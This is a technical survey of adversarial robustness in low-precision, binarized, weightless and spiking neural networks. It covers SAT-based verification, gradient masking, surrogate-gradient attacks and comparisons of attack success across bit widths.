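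A small change to the image can rarely produce all these ideal outputs. IProp therefore keeps the neurons that already have their ideal output and adds a few others at random. A solver then looks for outputs of the previous layer that would produce as much of this target as possible, and those outputs become the target for the next step back. At the first layer, the solver looks for pixel changes within ε that produce as much of that layer's target as possible. IProp runs the changed image through the real network and keeps the change if the target class's score has risen relative to the predicted class's. It begins by adding 5% of a layer's neurons at a time and halves this number after five rounds without progress. When several solutions are equally good, IProp takes the one closest to the network's current outputs, because earlier layers can probably produce it most easily.

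Khalil and colleagues tested networks with two to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons, using 100 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. A solver usually finished each layer's program within a few seconds. On small networks and budgets, IProp changed almost as many predictions as the full integer program. It also changed more predictions than a many-step version of FGSM on nearly every network and budget. FGSM hardly improved after the first 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later.

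FGSM therefore missed adversarial examples that existed. The thresholds are a likely cause. When Khalil and colleagues varied one input of a small network, the smooth version used to compute gradients behaved very differently from the real network. A saturated softmax can't explain the misses, because FGSM here directly maximized the difference between the two outputs. But their FGSM may have been weaker than necessary, because it seems to have used the smooth version in the forward pass too, which Athalye and colleagues had found to weaken attacks. Gupta and Ajanthan later found that temperature-scaled PGD changed more predictions than a solver-based attack, which also suggests that a well-adjusted gradient attack can compete with a time-limited search.

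### Turning the search into a proof

A defender wants to know that no adversarial example exists. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, translated a binarized network exactly into a Boolean formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds true-or-false values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist. The solver guesses some values and works out their consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the guesses responsible and avoids that combination from then on.

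They illustrate the translation with a neuron that has two inputs, weights of +1 and −1, and the usual learned rescaling. It outputs +1 when x₁ − x₂ is at least about −1.27. With inputs of ±1, the difference can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the neuron outputs −1 only when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1. The neuron can therefore be written as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", with no decimal numbers.

A larger neuron outputs +1 when at least D of its n inputs agree with their weights. If lᵢ means "input i agrees with its weight", and r(i, j) means "at least j of the first i inputs agree", then

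r(i, j) = r(i−1, j) or (lᵢ and r(i−1, j−1))

and the neuron's output is r(n, D). This takes roughly n · D helper variables per neuron. Narodytska and colleagues then added two conditions: no pixel changes by more than ε, and the network's answer differs from the correct label. Any solution to the complete formula is an adversarial example. If there is no solution, the solver has produced a certificate for that image.

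The network had four hidden layers, one with 200 neurons and three with 100, and first converted each pixel to a single bit. The formulas still averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. With 300 seconds per image, the solver decided 180 of 200 correctly classified MNIST digits at a budget of one brightness level, and 191 at five levels. A second version of the search split the network after its first layer, generated outputs for that layer, and checked whether the remaining layers could turn them into a wrong answer. If they couldn't, it ruled out those outputs and others that would fail for the same reason.

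On digits with photographic backgrounds, when each pixel could change by at most one brightness level, this second version certified 138 of 200 images, found adversarial examples for 53 and ran out of time on 9. With changes of up to five levels, it certified 4, found adversarial examples for 112 and left 84 undecided. Five levels is about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the usual MNIST limit of 0.3.

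### Exact verification of convolutional networks

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) made exact proofs fast enough for whole test sets by changing both the solver and the training. The solver, MiniSatCS, handles "at least D of n conditions hold" as a single rule and keeps running counts instead of adding helper variables. For example, if a neuron must output 0 and D − 1 of its conditions already hold, the solver immediately infers that all the others must fail. This made verification more than a hundred times faster on the paper's MNIST test network.

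Training had at least as large an effect. Spreading the zero weights more evenly across layers cut the average solving time for a small MNIST network from 756 seconds to 0.002, although the total share of zeros hardly changed. Another change penalized large values of D. In a larger MNIST network, the average D fell from 148 to 2.7 and the solving time fell from 2,443 seconds to 0.005. Clean accuracy fell too, from 98.88% to 96.26% on MNIST and from 53.91% to 35.17% on CIFAR-10.

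The larger network had four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Counting every output position as a neuron, that is about 48,000 neurons for an MNIST image and 62,000 for a CIFAR-10 image. Jia and Rinard trained it adversarially for each budget and compared it with published results for real-valued networks of the same design:

| Test set and L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy | Time per image | Real-valued: verified accuracy | Real-valued: time per image |
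|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% | 0.11 s | 95.6% | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% | 0.12 s | 59.6% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% | 0.18 s | 41.4% | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 0.18 s | 19.8% | 422 s |

Verified accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and that the solver proves have no adversarial example. The solver decided every image for the binarized networks. The real-valued figures cover only the first 1,000 images and are lower bounds where the verifier ran out of time, which it did on 24.1% of images at the MNIST budget of 0.3. They therefore don't show that the binarized network was more robust at that budget. The difference in speed is much clearer. Binarized networks also avoid a weakness of real-valued verification, which usually ignores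 rounding errors. Other researchers have constructed adversarial examples for real-valued networks that an exact verifier had declared robust.

The gap between accuracy under PGD and verified accuracy is the share of test images whose adversarial examples PGD misses. At the MNIST budget of 0.3, 100 steps of PGD missed adversarial examples for about 10% of test images. The gap was much larger for a network trained at 0.1 and tested at 0.3, which had 86.98% accuracy under PGD but only 40.14% verified by the solver. PGD can also rank networks wrongly. At a budget of 0.1, the network trained at 0.1 had higher accuracy under PGD than the one trained at 0.3 (95.47% against 94.82%) but lower verified accuracy (91.68% against 93.71%).

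Adversarial training is also less effective when the attack is weak. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training with PGD and the usual cut-off gradient produced a network with 22.79% accuracy under that attack but only 11.13% verified accuracy. Jia and Rinard replaced the cut-off with the smooth slope 1 − tanh²(αr), where r is the neuron's sum, and chose α to make the attack as strong as possible. Verified accuracy rose to 20.08%, and to 22.55% when they also trained on adversarial examples found by the solver.

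Binarization alone offered little protection in these tests. A small CIFAR-10 network trained without a defence had 55.22% clean accuracy, but its verified accuracy on 40 test images was zero at a perturbation budget of 2/255. A similar MNIST network had 52% verified accuracy on 40 images at a budget of 0.1.

### Checking the solver and the limits of scale

A certificate can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore made their solver write out a proof that a separate, formally verified program could check. Checking these proofs uncovered a bug in the solver that had caused wrong conclusions about some neurons and was difficult to detect with ordinary tests.

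They used 960 robustness problems that limit how many input bits an attacker may flip. No adversarial input exists in 125 of these, and the full procedure produced a checked proof for 124 of those within the time limit. When it did not write proofs, their solver decided each of the 960 problems within 75 seconds, while MiniSatCS needed up to 309 seconds.

Knowing how many adversarial inputs a network has can be more useful than knowing that some exist. Yang and colleagues estimated this number by adding random constraints that each roughly halve the set of solutions. If n solutions remain after m such constraints, the total is about n · 2ᵐ. They obtained checked counts for 827 of the 960 problems, using settings that put each estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with at least 80% confidence.

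Exact proofs now cover networks with tens of thousands of hidden neurons, up from about 500, but the larger networks need special training. When Jia and Rinard trained their larger MNIST network with the even spread of zeros but without the penalty on D, verification timed out after an hour on 26 of 40 images. Their most accurate fully verified CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of only 47%, compared with almost 88% for the fully binarized ResNet-18 that Gupta and Ajanthan attacked. Yang and colleagues leave large binarized vision and language models to future work.

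### Counting thresholds at the input

Part of a network's verified robustness can come from rounding its input. Jia and Rinard rounded MNIST pixels to multiples of 0.61, so a black pixel raised by 0.3 still rounds to 0. Most of an MNIST image is black, so an attacker has far fewer pixels whose changes reach the network.

Coutinho and colleagues turned this idea into a certificate for WiSARD, one of the weightless networks they attacked. WiSARD uses lookup tables instead of weights, so it isn't a binarized network in the usual sense. Each input value is compared with a set of thresholds to produce bits. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, for example, 0.7 becomes 1110. WiSARD groups the bits into tuples, and each tuple serves as an address in a table. Every class has its own tables, and training marks the addresses that occur in that class's examples. To classify a new input, WiSARD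 counts how many of each class's tables have a mark at the addressed position. This count is the class's response, and WiSARD picks the class with the largest response.

An input value xⱼ that can move by at most ε can cross a threshold τ only if τ lies within ε of it. The number of bits that can change is therefore at most

H = the number of input–threshold pairs with |xⱼ − τ| ≤ ε

If H is zero, no attack within the budget can change anything the network computes. For the input (0.34, 0.74), with the four thresholds above and ε = 0.07, the first value can range from 0.27 to 0.41, which includes only the threshold 0.4. The second can range from 0.67 to 0.81, which includes only 0.8, so at most two bits can change.

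Suppose the bits that can change belong to q different tuples. Each of these can lower the correct class's response by at most 1 and raise a competitor's by at most 1, so the gap between them can shrink by at most 2q. The prediction is therefore certain to survive if

R(correct class) − R(strongest competitor) > 2q

A lead of more than 4 certifies the input if the two bits in the example are in different tuples, but a lead of more than 2 is enough if they are in the same tuple.

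This certificate takes far less computation than a SAT proof, but it assumes the worst case at every table. The MNIST version of WiSARD has 50 tables per class, so its lead can't exceed 50 and the certificate never applies once 25 tuples are exposed. Coutinho and colleagues' proof covers only the standard design with exact tables, so variants that save memory with Bloom filters, which hash addresses into shared positions, would need a new proof.

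The position of the thresholds matters as well as their number. BTHOWeN, a weightless network that uses Bloom filters, places them where the training data are densest. In one illustration, a pixel's four thresholds lie between about 0.76 and 0.84, so changing the pixel's value from 0.75 to 0.85 changes its code from 0000 to 1111. Random changes of 0.1 per pixel cut BTHOWeN's MNIST accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%. With evenly spaced thresholds and everything else unchanged, its accuracy was 94.16% on clean images and 94.33% under the same noise.

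### Attack results for weightless networks

The annealing and transfer attacks by Coutinho and colleagues succeeded more often against standard WiSARD as its number of thresholds rose. The annealing success rates below are shares of correctly classified images (L2 budget 3), and the transfer success rates are shares of the examples that fooled the substitute (L∞ budget 0.15). MI-FGSM is a multi-step form of FGSM with momentum.

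| Thresholds per pixel | Pixels that can cross a threshold at 0.15 | Simulated annealing | FGSM transfer | MI-FGSM transfer | PGD transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 60.2% | 3.87% | 7.43% | 4.18% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 74.9% | 7.09% | 15.00% | 8.22% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 89.6% | 21.15% | 25.45% | 17.12% |
| 6 | 100% | 94.8% | 23.61% | 39.68% | 30.80% |

The size of the change needed to cross a threshold helps explain the annealing results. With one threshold, at 0.5, an L2 budget of 3 can flip 36 black pixels, since 36 × 0.5² = 9 = 3². With six thresholds, the lowest is at 1/7, and the same budget can move 441 black pixels across it.

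The number of exposed pixels doesn't predict the transfer results as well. Going from four thresholds to six exposes every pixel, but FGSM transfer rises by only about 2.5 percentage points, while PGD transfer nearly doubles. Crossing a threshold changes an address, but the new address may give the same response as the old one.

### Tests on intrusion detection

Weightless networks are attractive for intrusion detection, where a small device must classify network traffic quickly. Coutinho and colleagues tested standard WiSARD and a Bloom-filter version on three traffic datasets, with features scaled to between 0 and 1. They attacked both networks with two kinds of random noise and with FGSM examples (L∞ budget 0.3) transferred from a substitute model. The attacks changed the traffic features but not the stored tables.

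Transferred FGSM lowered the accuracy of standard WiSARD by an average of 36 percentage points across many configurations. The detector then classified 48% of malicious samples as normal and raised false alarms on 55% of normal ones. Random L∞ noise of the same size lowered accuracy by 24 points, so an attacker could do much of the damage without any knowledge of the detector. Both perturbations changed features by up to 0.3, which is large for features that range from 0 to 1.

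Accuracy can stay high despite these failures when most traffic is normal. On the CICIDS dataset, standard WiSARD averaged 84% accuracy over the three perturbations when separating malicious from normal traffic, but missed 85% of malicious samples. When the Bloom-filter version also had to identify the type of attack, perturbation raised its accuracy by 18 points, even though it labeled 88% of malicious samples as normal.

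These miss rates include attacks the detector would have missed anyway, so they overstate the effect of the perturbations. The altered records may also not match any traffic an attacker could send, because the perturbations were not constrained to keep whole-number features whole or to preserve dependencies between features.

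## Robustness at one bit, a few bits and full precision

To learn whether low precision itself makes a network harder to fool, researchers have to compare networks with the same design, training and clean accuracy, under attacks that work equally well on each. Few studies do all of this. Those that come closest find almost no difference in robustness between 8-bit and 32-bit networks. Networks with two to four bits lose most of their apparent advantage under a suitable attack, and the results for one-bit networks conflict.

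### How rounding absorbs or enlarges a change

Low-precision networks usually round the signals between layers as well as the weights. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, round a signal x between 0 and 1 to n bits by the rule

Q(x) = round((2ⁿ − 1) · x) / (2ⁿ − 1)

Two-bit quantization rounds each signal to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, with boundaries at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. If an attacker raises a signal from 0.40 to 0.45, both values round to 1/3, so the next layer receives no change. If the signal starts at 0.48, the same increase takes it to 0.53, which rounds to 2/3, so the next layer receives a change of 1/3 instead of 0.05.

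The error can then spread. Suppose a neuron in the next layer multiplies this signal by 0.6 and adds 0.25 from its other inputs. Its sum rises from 0.45 to 0.65, so its rounded output also jumps from 1/3 to 2/3. At full precision, the sum would rise only from 0.538 to 0.568. After two layers, the change in the 2-bit network is eleven times as large as the change at full precision.

For a signal at a random position, the two effects roughly cancel. A push of 0.05 crosses a boundary about 15% of the time and changes the output by 1/3 when it does, so the average change is 0.05. An attacker can do better by targeting signals close to a boundary, if the attack can find them. With eight bits, the steps are only 1/255, so the same push crosses 12 or 13 boundaries and comes out almost unchanged.

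Bernhard and colleagues credit Ji Lin, Chuang Gan and Song Han with showing both effects experimentally in an earlier study, though only under FGSM. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found a matching pattern in ResNet-34 networks for ImageNet. At small budgets, the 2-bit and 4-bit versions were more accurate than the 32-bit one, but their accuracy fell faster as the budget grew. According to the paper, low precision distorts the gradient, so part of the advantage at small budgets may come from a weaker attack.

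### One to four bits under the same attacks

Bernhard and colleagues trained networks of one design at several precisions, keeping the input layer and last layer at full precision. They attacked them with FGSM, BIM (an iterative FGSM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack, using the straight-through estimator. They also used two attacks that estimate gradients from the network's outputs. ZOO does this by changing one pixel at a time by a tiny amount, and SPSA by changing all pixels at once in random directions. For the CIFAR-10 accuracies below, FGSM, BIM and SPSA had an L∞ budget of 0.03, while Carlini-Wagner and ZOO looked for a small L2 change without a fixed budget.

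| Bits for weights and activations | No attack | FGSM | BIM | SPSA | ZOO | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 66% | 66% | 16% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 87% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 83% | 6% |
| 4 | 88% | 18% | 6% | 0% | 73% | 5% |
| 32 | 89% | 12% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

SPSA fooled the 2-bit network on every image tested, although the network looks extremely robust when judged by ZOO alone. ZOO estimates the slope from tiny input changes, which often either disappear in the rounding, giving an estimate of zero, or cross a rounding boundary, giving a huge one. Rounding therefore seems to protect the network mostly because it prevents ZOO from estimating the slope accurately. Clean accuracy at two and four bits was within two percentage points of the 32-bit network's, so the comparison at those precisions is reasonably fair.

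The one-bit network's robustness is harder to judge because its clean accuracy was ten points lower and SPSA did far more damage than BIM, a sign of gradient masking. Bernhard and colleagues did not rescale the logits either, and the temperature-scaled attack later reduced the accuracy of similar binarized networks to almost zero. The 16% accuracy measured under SPSA therefore probably overstates the network's robustness.

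Rounding only the weights gave no protection. With one-bit weights and full-precision activations, accuracy was 7% under BIM and 0% under ZOO, the same as for the 32-bit network.

### Binarized networks on two datasets

*ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a much broader comparison at one bit. The team trained a 32-bit ResNet-18 and seven binarized versions: BNN, XNOR-Net, DoReFa, Bi-Real Net, XNOR-Net++, ReActNet and ReCU. They used ten attacks in their standard form. The white-box attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. The black-box attacks SPSA, NATTACK and Square Attack use the class scores, while Boundary Attack and Evolutionary Attack use only the chosen class. The tenth attack transfers examples from another network.

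To allow for differences in clean accuracy, Zhao and colleagues divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. The table gives these ratios, averaged over each group of attacks, with the range across the seven binarized networks.

| | CIFAR-10, 32-bit | CIFAR-10, binarized | ImageNet, 32-bit | ImageNet, binarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.7% | 90.3–91.7% | 69.3% | 54.4–60.1% |
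| White-box attacks | 32.2% | 6.1–20.8% | 14.2% | 27.1–50.5% |
| Attacks using class scores | 27.9% | 24.1–32.6% | 10.9% | 19.5–21.7% |
| Attacks using only the chosen class | 50.7% | 73.3–78.1% | 64.4% | 73.1–77.6% |

Under white-box attacks, the binarized networks were less robust than the 32-bit network on CIFAR-10 but more robust on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gap is partly due to attacks that were too weak to break the 32-bit network completely. PGD left that network with a ratio of 7.9% at an L∞ budget of 0.03. At almost the same budget, Gupta and Ajanthan's PGD reduced a floating-point ResNet-18 to zero accuracy.

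On ImageNet, a budget of 0.03 reduced the binarized networks' accuracy to zero, so Zhao and colleagues compared the networks at 0.003. The binarized networks led at that budget, and the lead remains when the scores, which are divided by clean accuracy, are converted back to shares of all images. The white-box averages are then about 27% for BNN, the most robust of the seven, and 10% for the 32-bit network. But clean accuracy differed by 15 points between these two, and BNN is the original design without scale factors, so large logits can mask its gradient. Without a rescaled attack, it's unclear how much of the lead is real.

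To find out why the ranking changed, Zhao and colleagues built a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With 6,000 training images per class, the 32-bit network was more robust than BNN under PGD, but with fewer images the order reversed. BNN was also more robust when both networks were made one-eighth as wide. Changing the image resolution did not reverse the order. The ranking therefore depended on the amount of training data and network capacity, so a comparison on a single dataset can favor either network.

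The binarized networks' advantage against black-box attacks overstates their robustness. On CIFAR-10, Evolutionary Attack left them with ratios of 79% to 82%, compared with 38% for the 32-bit network. PGD, at the same budget of 0.03, left the binarized networks with less than 5%, so nearly every image had an adversarial example within the budget. Evolutionary Attack missed most of these in 10,000 queries. Against Boundary Attack, the binarized networks had a much smaller advantage on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the attack did more damage to them than to the 32-bit network. Zhao and colleagues suggest that binarized networks depend on smaller regions of the image, which a limited search is less likely to hit. The search could also fail because rounding absorbs its trial changes.

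### Defences that helped, and a warning sign

Zhao and colleagues also tested five defences on CIFAR-10. Two were forms of adversarial training: the usual one with PGD, and TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against stable predictions near each image. The others compressed the image as a JPEG, reduced its colour depth, or resized and padded it at random. These are the ratios at an L∞ budget of 0.03:

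| Defence | 32-bit, PGD | 32-bit, Square | BNN, PGD | BNN, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 18.2% | 2.8% | 17.5% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 52.8% | 55.3% | 68.0% | 22.2% |
| TRADES | 60.2% | 61.3% | 65.4% | 46.8% |
| JPEG compression | 82.1% | 82.2% | 48.7% | 83.4% |
| Lower colour depth | 45.1% | 83.4% | 8.2% | 48.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | 12.4% | 65.7% | 4.2% | 75.9% |

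The undefended 32-bit figure under PGD differs from the 7.9% in the main comparison, so small differences here mean little. After adversarial training with PGD, BNN kept 68.0% accuracy under PGD but only 22.2% under the black-box Square Attack, hardly more than without a defence. The 32-bit network shows no such gap, so most of BNN's gain seems to come from PGD failing on the retrained network. Jia and Rinard saw a similar problem when they trained binarized networks with a poor gradient. TRADES kept more of its benefit under Square Attack than adversarial training with PGD did.

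JPEG compression has the best or nearly the best figures in three of the four columns. But compression is itself a rounding step that blocks gradients, so these results can't be trusted without testing an attack that passes a substitute gradient through it, as Athalye and colleagues recommend.

### Eight-bit networks on microcontrollers

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, concluded that 8-bit networks, which many small devices run, were generally more robust than 16-bit and 32-bit versions. They rounded each network after training and tested the networks on CIFAR-10, person detection and coffee plant disease recognition. Clean accuracy was similar, at 87.5% for 8 bits and 88.3% for 32 bits on CIFAR-10.

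Costa and Pinto recognized that gradient masking made the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network look more robust than it was. Square Attack with an L∞ limit, run directly on each network, left the 32-bit network with 6.1% accuracy, the 16-bit one with 16.4% and the 8-bit one with 82.3%. But when they ran the attack on the 32-bit network and transferred the resulting images, the 8-bit network's accuracy fell to 29.9%. ZOO did not change the images when it attacked the 8-bit network directly, but its transferred examples cut accuracy to 39.6%. They estimated that 88% of the 8-bit network's gradients were zero, compared with 70% at full precision.

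They also argued that images lie further from the decision boundary in 8-bit networks. Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it back towards the original, stopped at an average L2 distance of 1.38 for the 8-bit network and 0.19 for the 32-bit one. The search gives only an upper limit on the true distance, and the transfer results show that 1.38 was far too high. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes APGD and Square Attack, made adversarial examples on the 32-bit network at an average distance of only 0.17, and these examples reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%.

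Costa and Pinto configured each attack for the 32-bit network and reused its settings at lower precision. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) avoided the rounding by running FGSM and PGD on smooth substitute networks, each trained on 50,000 images labelled with the class the target network chose. On CIFAR-10, the substitutes agreed with the 8-bit network on about 83% of images. Collecting the labels would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller. Square Attack would need at least 9.3 hours on the fastest microcontroller.

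With an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 1,000 test images, the transferred examples gave these accuracies:

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 32-bit | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Person detection, 8-bit | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Person detection, 32-bit | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

Huckelberry and colleagues say that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. The table doesn't support this, because the attack worked about equally well at both precisions. Their evidence is that other attacks did better against 32-bit networks, but they took those figures from Costa and Pinto, who used different budgets. A simpler reading is that masking made the older attacks fail on 8-bit networks, and a smooth substitute removes that obstacle.

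In *GenoArmory* (2025), two attacks succeeded less often on 8-bit versions of models that process DNA sequences than on the originals. The size of the drop depended on the rounding method, and some of it could again have occurred because rounding weakened the attacks themselves.

### Eight-bit decoders of brain signals

*AERIAL* provides the cleanest comparison of precision alone. Its networks use signals from 22 scalp electrodes to classify which of four movements a person is imagining. The study covers nine people, two network designs and three training runs. To attack the 8-bit networks, *AERIAL* simulated the rounding with a substitute gradient, then ran PGD with 20 steps and five random starts. In a pilot, 50 steps did no more damage than 10.

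The EEGNet design had a clean accuracy of 57.4% at both 32 and 8 bits. PGD with a budget of 0.005 on standardized signals reduced it to 22.8% at 32 bits and to almost the same figure at 8 bits. Training the network with the rounding in place made no difference. The other design, ShallowConvNet, kept 42.4% accuracy under attack at 32 bits and 42.1% at 8 bits. On a low-power board, the rounded networks gave the same answer as the simulation in 95% to 98% of cases, with and without an attack, though the board still ran some operations at 32 bits.

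A side experiment shows why robustness comparisons need networks with matching clean accuracy. With 70% of its weights removed, EEGNet had an accuracy of 24.0% under PGD, slightly higher than that of the intact network. But its clean accuracy was only 26.0%, about chance level for four movements.

### Transfer between precisions

*AERIAL* measures transfer by comparing the damage from a transferred attack with the damage from a direct one:

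transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transfer) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

Adversarial examples made on the 32-bit EEGNet had a transfer efficiency of 0.994 on the 8-bit version, and those made on the 8-bit version had an efficiency of 0.997 on the 32-bit one. The gradients of the two versions pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. Removing half the weights reduced transfer more than rounding did, lowering efficiency to 0.963 and 0.928.

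Costa and Pinto found that adversarial examples transferred much less consistently from 32 to 8 bits. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool examples left the 8-bit network with 78.4% accuracy, while examples from the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack left it with 5.6%. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, so a little rounding can move the image back. Costa and Pinto also blame misaligned gradients and report a cosine similarity of 0 between the 32-bit and 16-bit CIFAR-10 networks. That is hard to reconcile with the AutoAttack results, since its examples left these networks with 7.1% and 8.0% accuracy.

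Adversarial examples transfer less well at one bit, and how well they transfer depends on the direction. In experiments by Bernhard and colleagues, SPSA examples made on the one-bit network reduced its accuracy to 16%, but the 32-bit network still reached 81% on them. Examples made on the 32-bit network left the one-bit network with 64%. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry on CIFAR-10, where examples made on binarized networks sharply reduced the 32-bit network's accuracy. On ImageNet, examples transferred poorly between binarized and 32-bit networks, although they transferred well among the binarized networks on both datasets.

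*TREND* (2020) found that networks whose input images had only one or two bits per colour channel were hard to attack by transfer. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) reports that quantizing the attacker's substitute network weakens transfer to networks of the same architecture but strengthens it to networks of other architectures. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, adversarial patches, which replace a small area of the image, transferred well from 32-bit networks to networks with as few as two bits. Rounding doesn't remove the large pixel changes a patch can make.

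Bernhard and colleagues tried to use the poor transfer of adversarial examples as a defence by combining networks with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 32 bits. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble gave a prediction only when at least four of the five networks agreed, which they did on 87% of clean images. It rejected or correctly classified 60% of Carlini-Wagner examples made on the 32-bit network, but only 44% of those made with BIM. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements it.

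## Gradient attacks on spiking networks

A spiking neuron compares its summed input with a threshold at every time step, whereas a binarized neuron does so only once. An attacker therefore needs a surrogate gradient, an artificial slope used in place of the threshold's true one, for every neuron at every step. Changing only the surrogate can raise an attack's success rate from below 20% to above 90%, so most work on attacking spiking networks has focused on finding better surrogates.

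### One attack from start to finish

Suppose an attacker knows the weights, thresholds and leak of a spiking CIFAR-10 classifier that runs for four time steps. The image first has to become a sequence. Direct coding repeats the image at every step. Poisson coding makes each pixel fire at random, so a pixel of brightness 0.7 might arrive as 1, 0, 1, 1.

The attacker runs the network with its real thresholds and stores each neuron's potential u(t) and output s(t). The attacker then unrolls this run, treating it as four copies of the network, one for each time step. Spikes travel from layer to layer within each copy, and the only link between copies is the potential that remains in each neuron after the leak and any reset. Backpropagation works on the unrolled network as it does on any deep network.

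It begins at the loss and goes through the copies from last to first. Let e(t) be the slope of the loss with respect to a neuron's potential, and a(t) the slope with respect to its output. The neuron's update rule then gives

e(t) = g(u(t) − V) · a(t) + τ · (1 − s(t)) · e(t+1)

a(t) = Σ wₖ eₖ(t) − τ · u(t) · e(t+1)

where g is the surrogate and the sum runs over the neurons k in the next layer that receive the spike. The potential affects the loss in two ways: it can cause a spike now, and what remains of it carries over to the next step. The last term in the second line comes from the reset, since a spike wipes out potential that would otherwise have carried over. Everything here is exact except g.

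With direct coding, the same pixel enters all four copies, so the attacker adds the pixel's four slopes. If they are +0.3, −0.1, +0.2 and −0.1, the total is +0.3, and PGD raises the pixel by one step. The attacker then projects the image back into the budget, runs it through the real network and repeats the process.

Poisson coding compares each pixel's brightness with random thresholds to produce the bits that enter the network. In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023) treat this encoder's slope as 1, because the average of the random bits equals the pixel's brightness. Each run draws new bits, so an attacker can also average the gradients from several runs.

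An attacker can't read the surrogate g from a copy of the finished network, because the network uses g only in training. Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, call this the problem of invisible surrogate gradients. Even with every weight, the attacker may have to guess g, and the designers' choice may not be the best one for an attack.

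### Seven surrogates, one attack

Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, in *Attacking the Spike*, measured how much the choice of surrogate gradient affects an attack's success. They ran APGD with seven surrogates, changing only the curve used in the backward pass. Each test used 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly, or 2,000 for ImageNet. The table gives the share of these images that the network misclassified after the attack, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0062 on ImageNet.

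| Surrogate | VGG-16 converted from an ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 trained as a spiking network, CIFAR-10 | Spiking ResNet-18, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.1% | 94.6% | 67.8% |
| Bell curve | 93.1% | 90.6% | 59.4% |
| Triangle | 93.5% | 89.9% | 60.4% |
| Rectangle | 90.2% | 75.1% | 35.1% |
| Sigmoid | 41.7% | 78.8% | 54.0% |
| Fast sigmoid | 83.5% | 17.4% | 51.2% |
| Piecewise exponential | 21.8% | 19.6% | 70.4% |

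Someone who tested the second network with only the fast sigmoid would have concluded that it resisted more than 80% of attacks. The arctangent curve is the safest choice in this table, but no curve is best in every case. The piecewise exponential, for example, is nearly useless on CIFAR-10 but the best of the seven on ImageNet.

It's hard to say from the formulas why a curve fails. The arctangent's slope is 1/(1 + π²x²) at a distance x from the threshold, so it falls to 9% of its peak at a distance of 1. The fast sigmoid still has 40% of its peak there, so it gives much more weight to neurons that a small change won't flip, which is also what went wrong with the straight-through estimator in the earlier example. But the ordinary sigmoid has 79% of its peak at that distance and did far better than the fast sigmoid on the second network.

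The surrogate used to train a network is not always the most effective one for attacking it. Xu and colleagues also attacked networks trained with HIRE, which adds crafted noise to the training images. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate from HIRE's own training was the most effective of eight, with a success rate of 98.5%. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 68.0%, while the triangle surrogate reached 95.9% and the piecewise exponential 26.2%.

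The width of the surrogate gradient affects an attack's success even when its shape stays the same. Lun and colleagues trained a spiking ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a rectangular surrogate and attacked it with FGSM at 8/255. When the attack used the same rectangle as training, the network misclassified 52.4% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Doubling the rectangle's width raised this to 64.1%, and halving it lowered it to 27.2%. A narrow rectangle gives a slope of zero to every neuron whose membrane potential is outside a thin band around the threshold, so most of the gradient disappears.

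### Replacing spikes with firing rates

Bu and colleagues worked with firing rates instead of individual spikes. They first tested whether spike timing matters in typical image classifiers by randomly shuffling each neuron's spikes, which preserves their number but not their timing. For a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with a leak factor of 0.9, accuracy fell only from 93.03% to 92.55%. Even on CIFAR10-DVS, a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera, it fell only from 77.0% to 75.4%. Yu, Liu and colleagues, who built a faster training method on the same idea, also treat the firing rate as a primary carrier of information in these networks.

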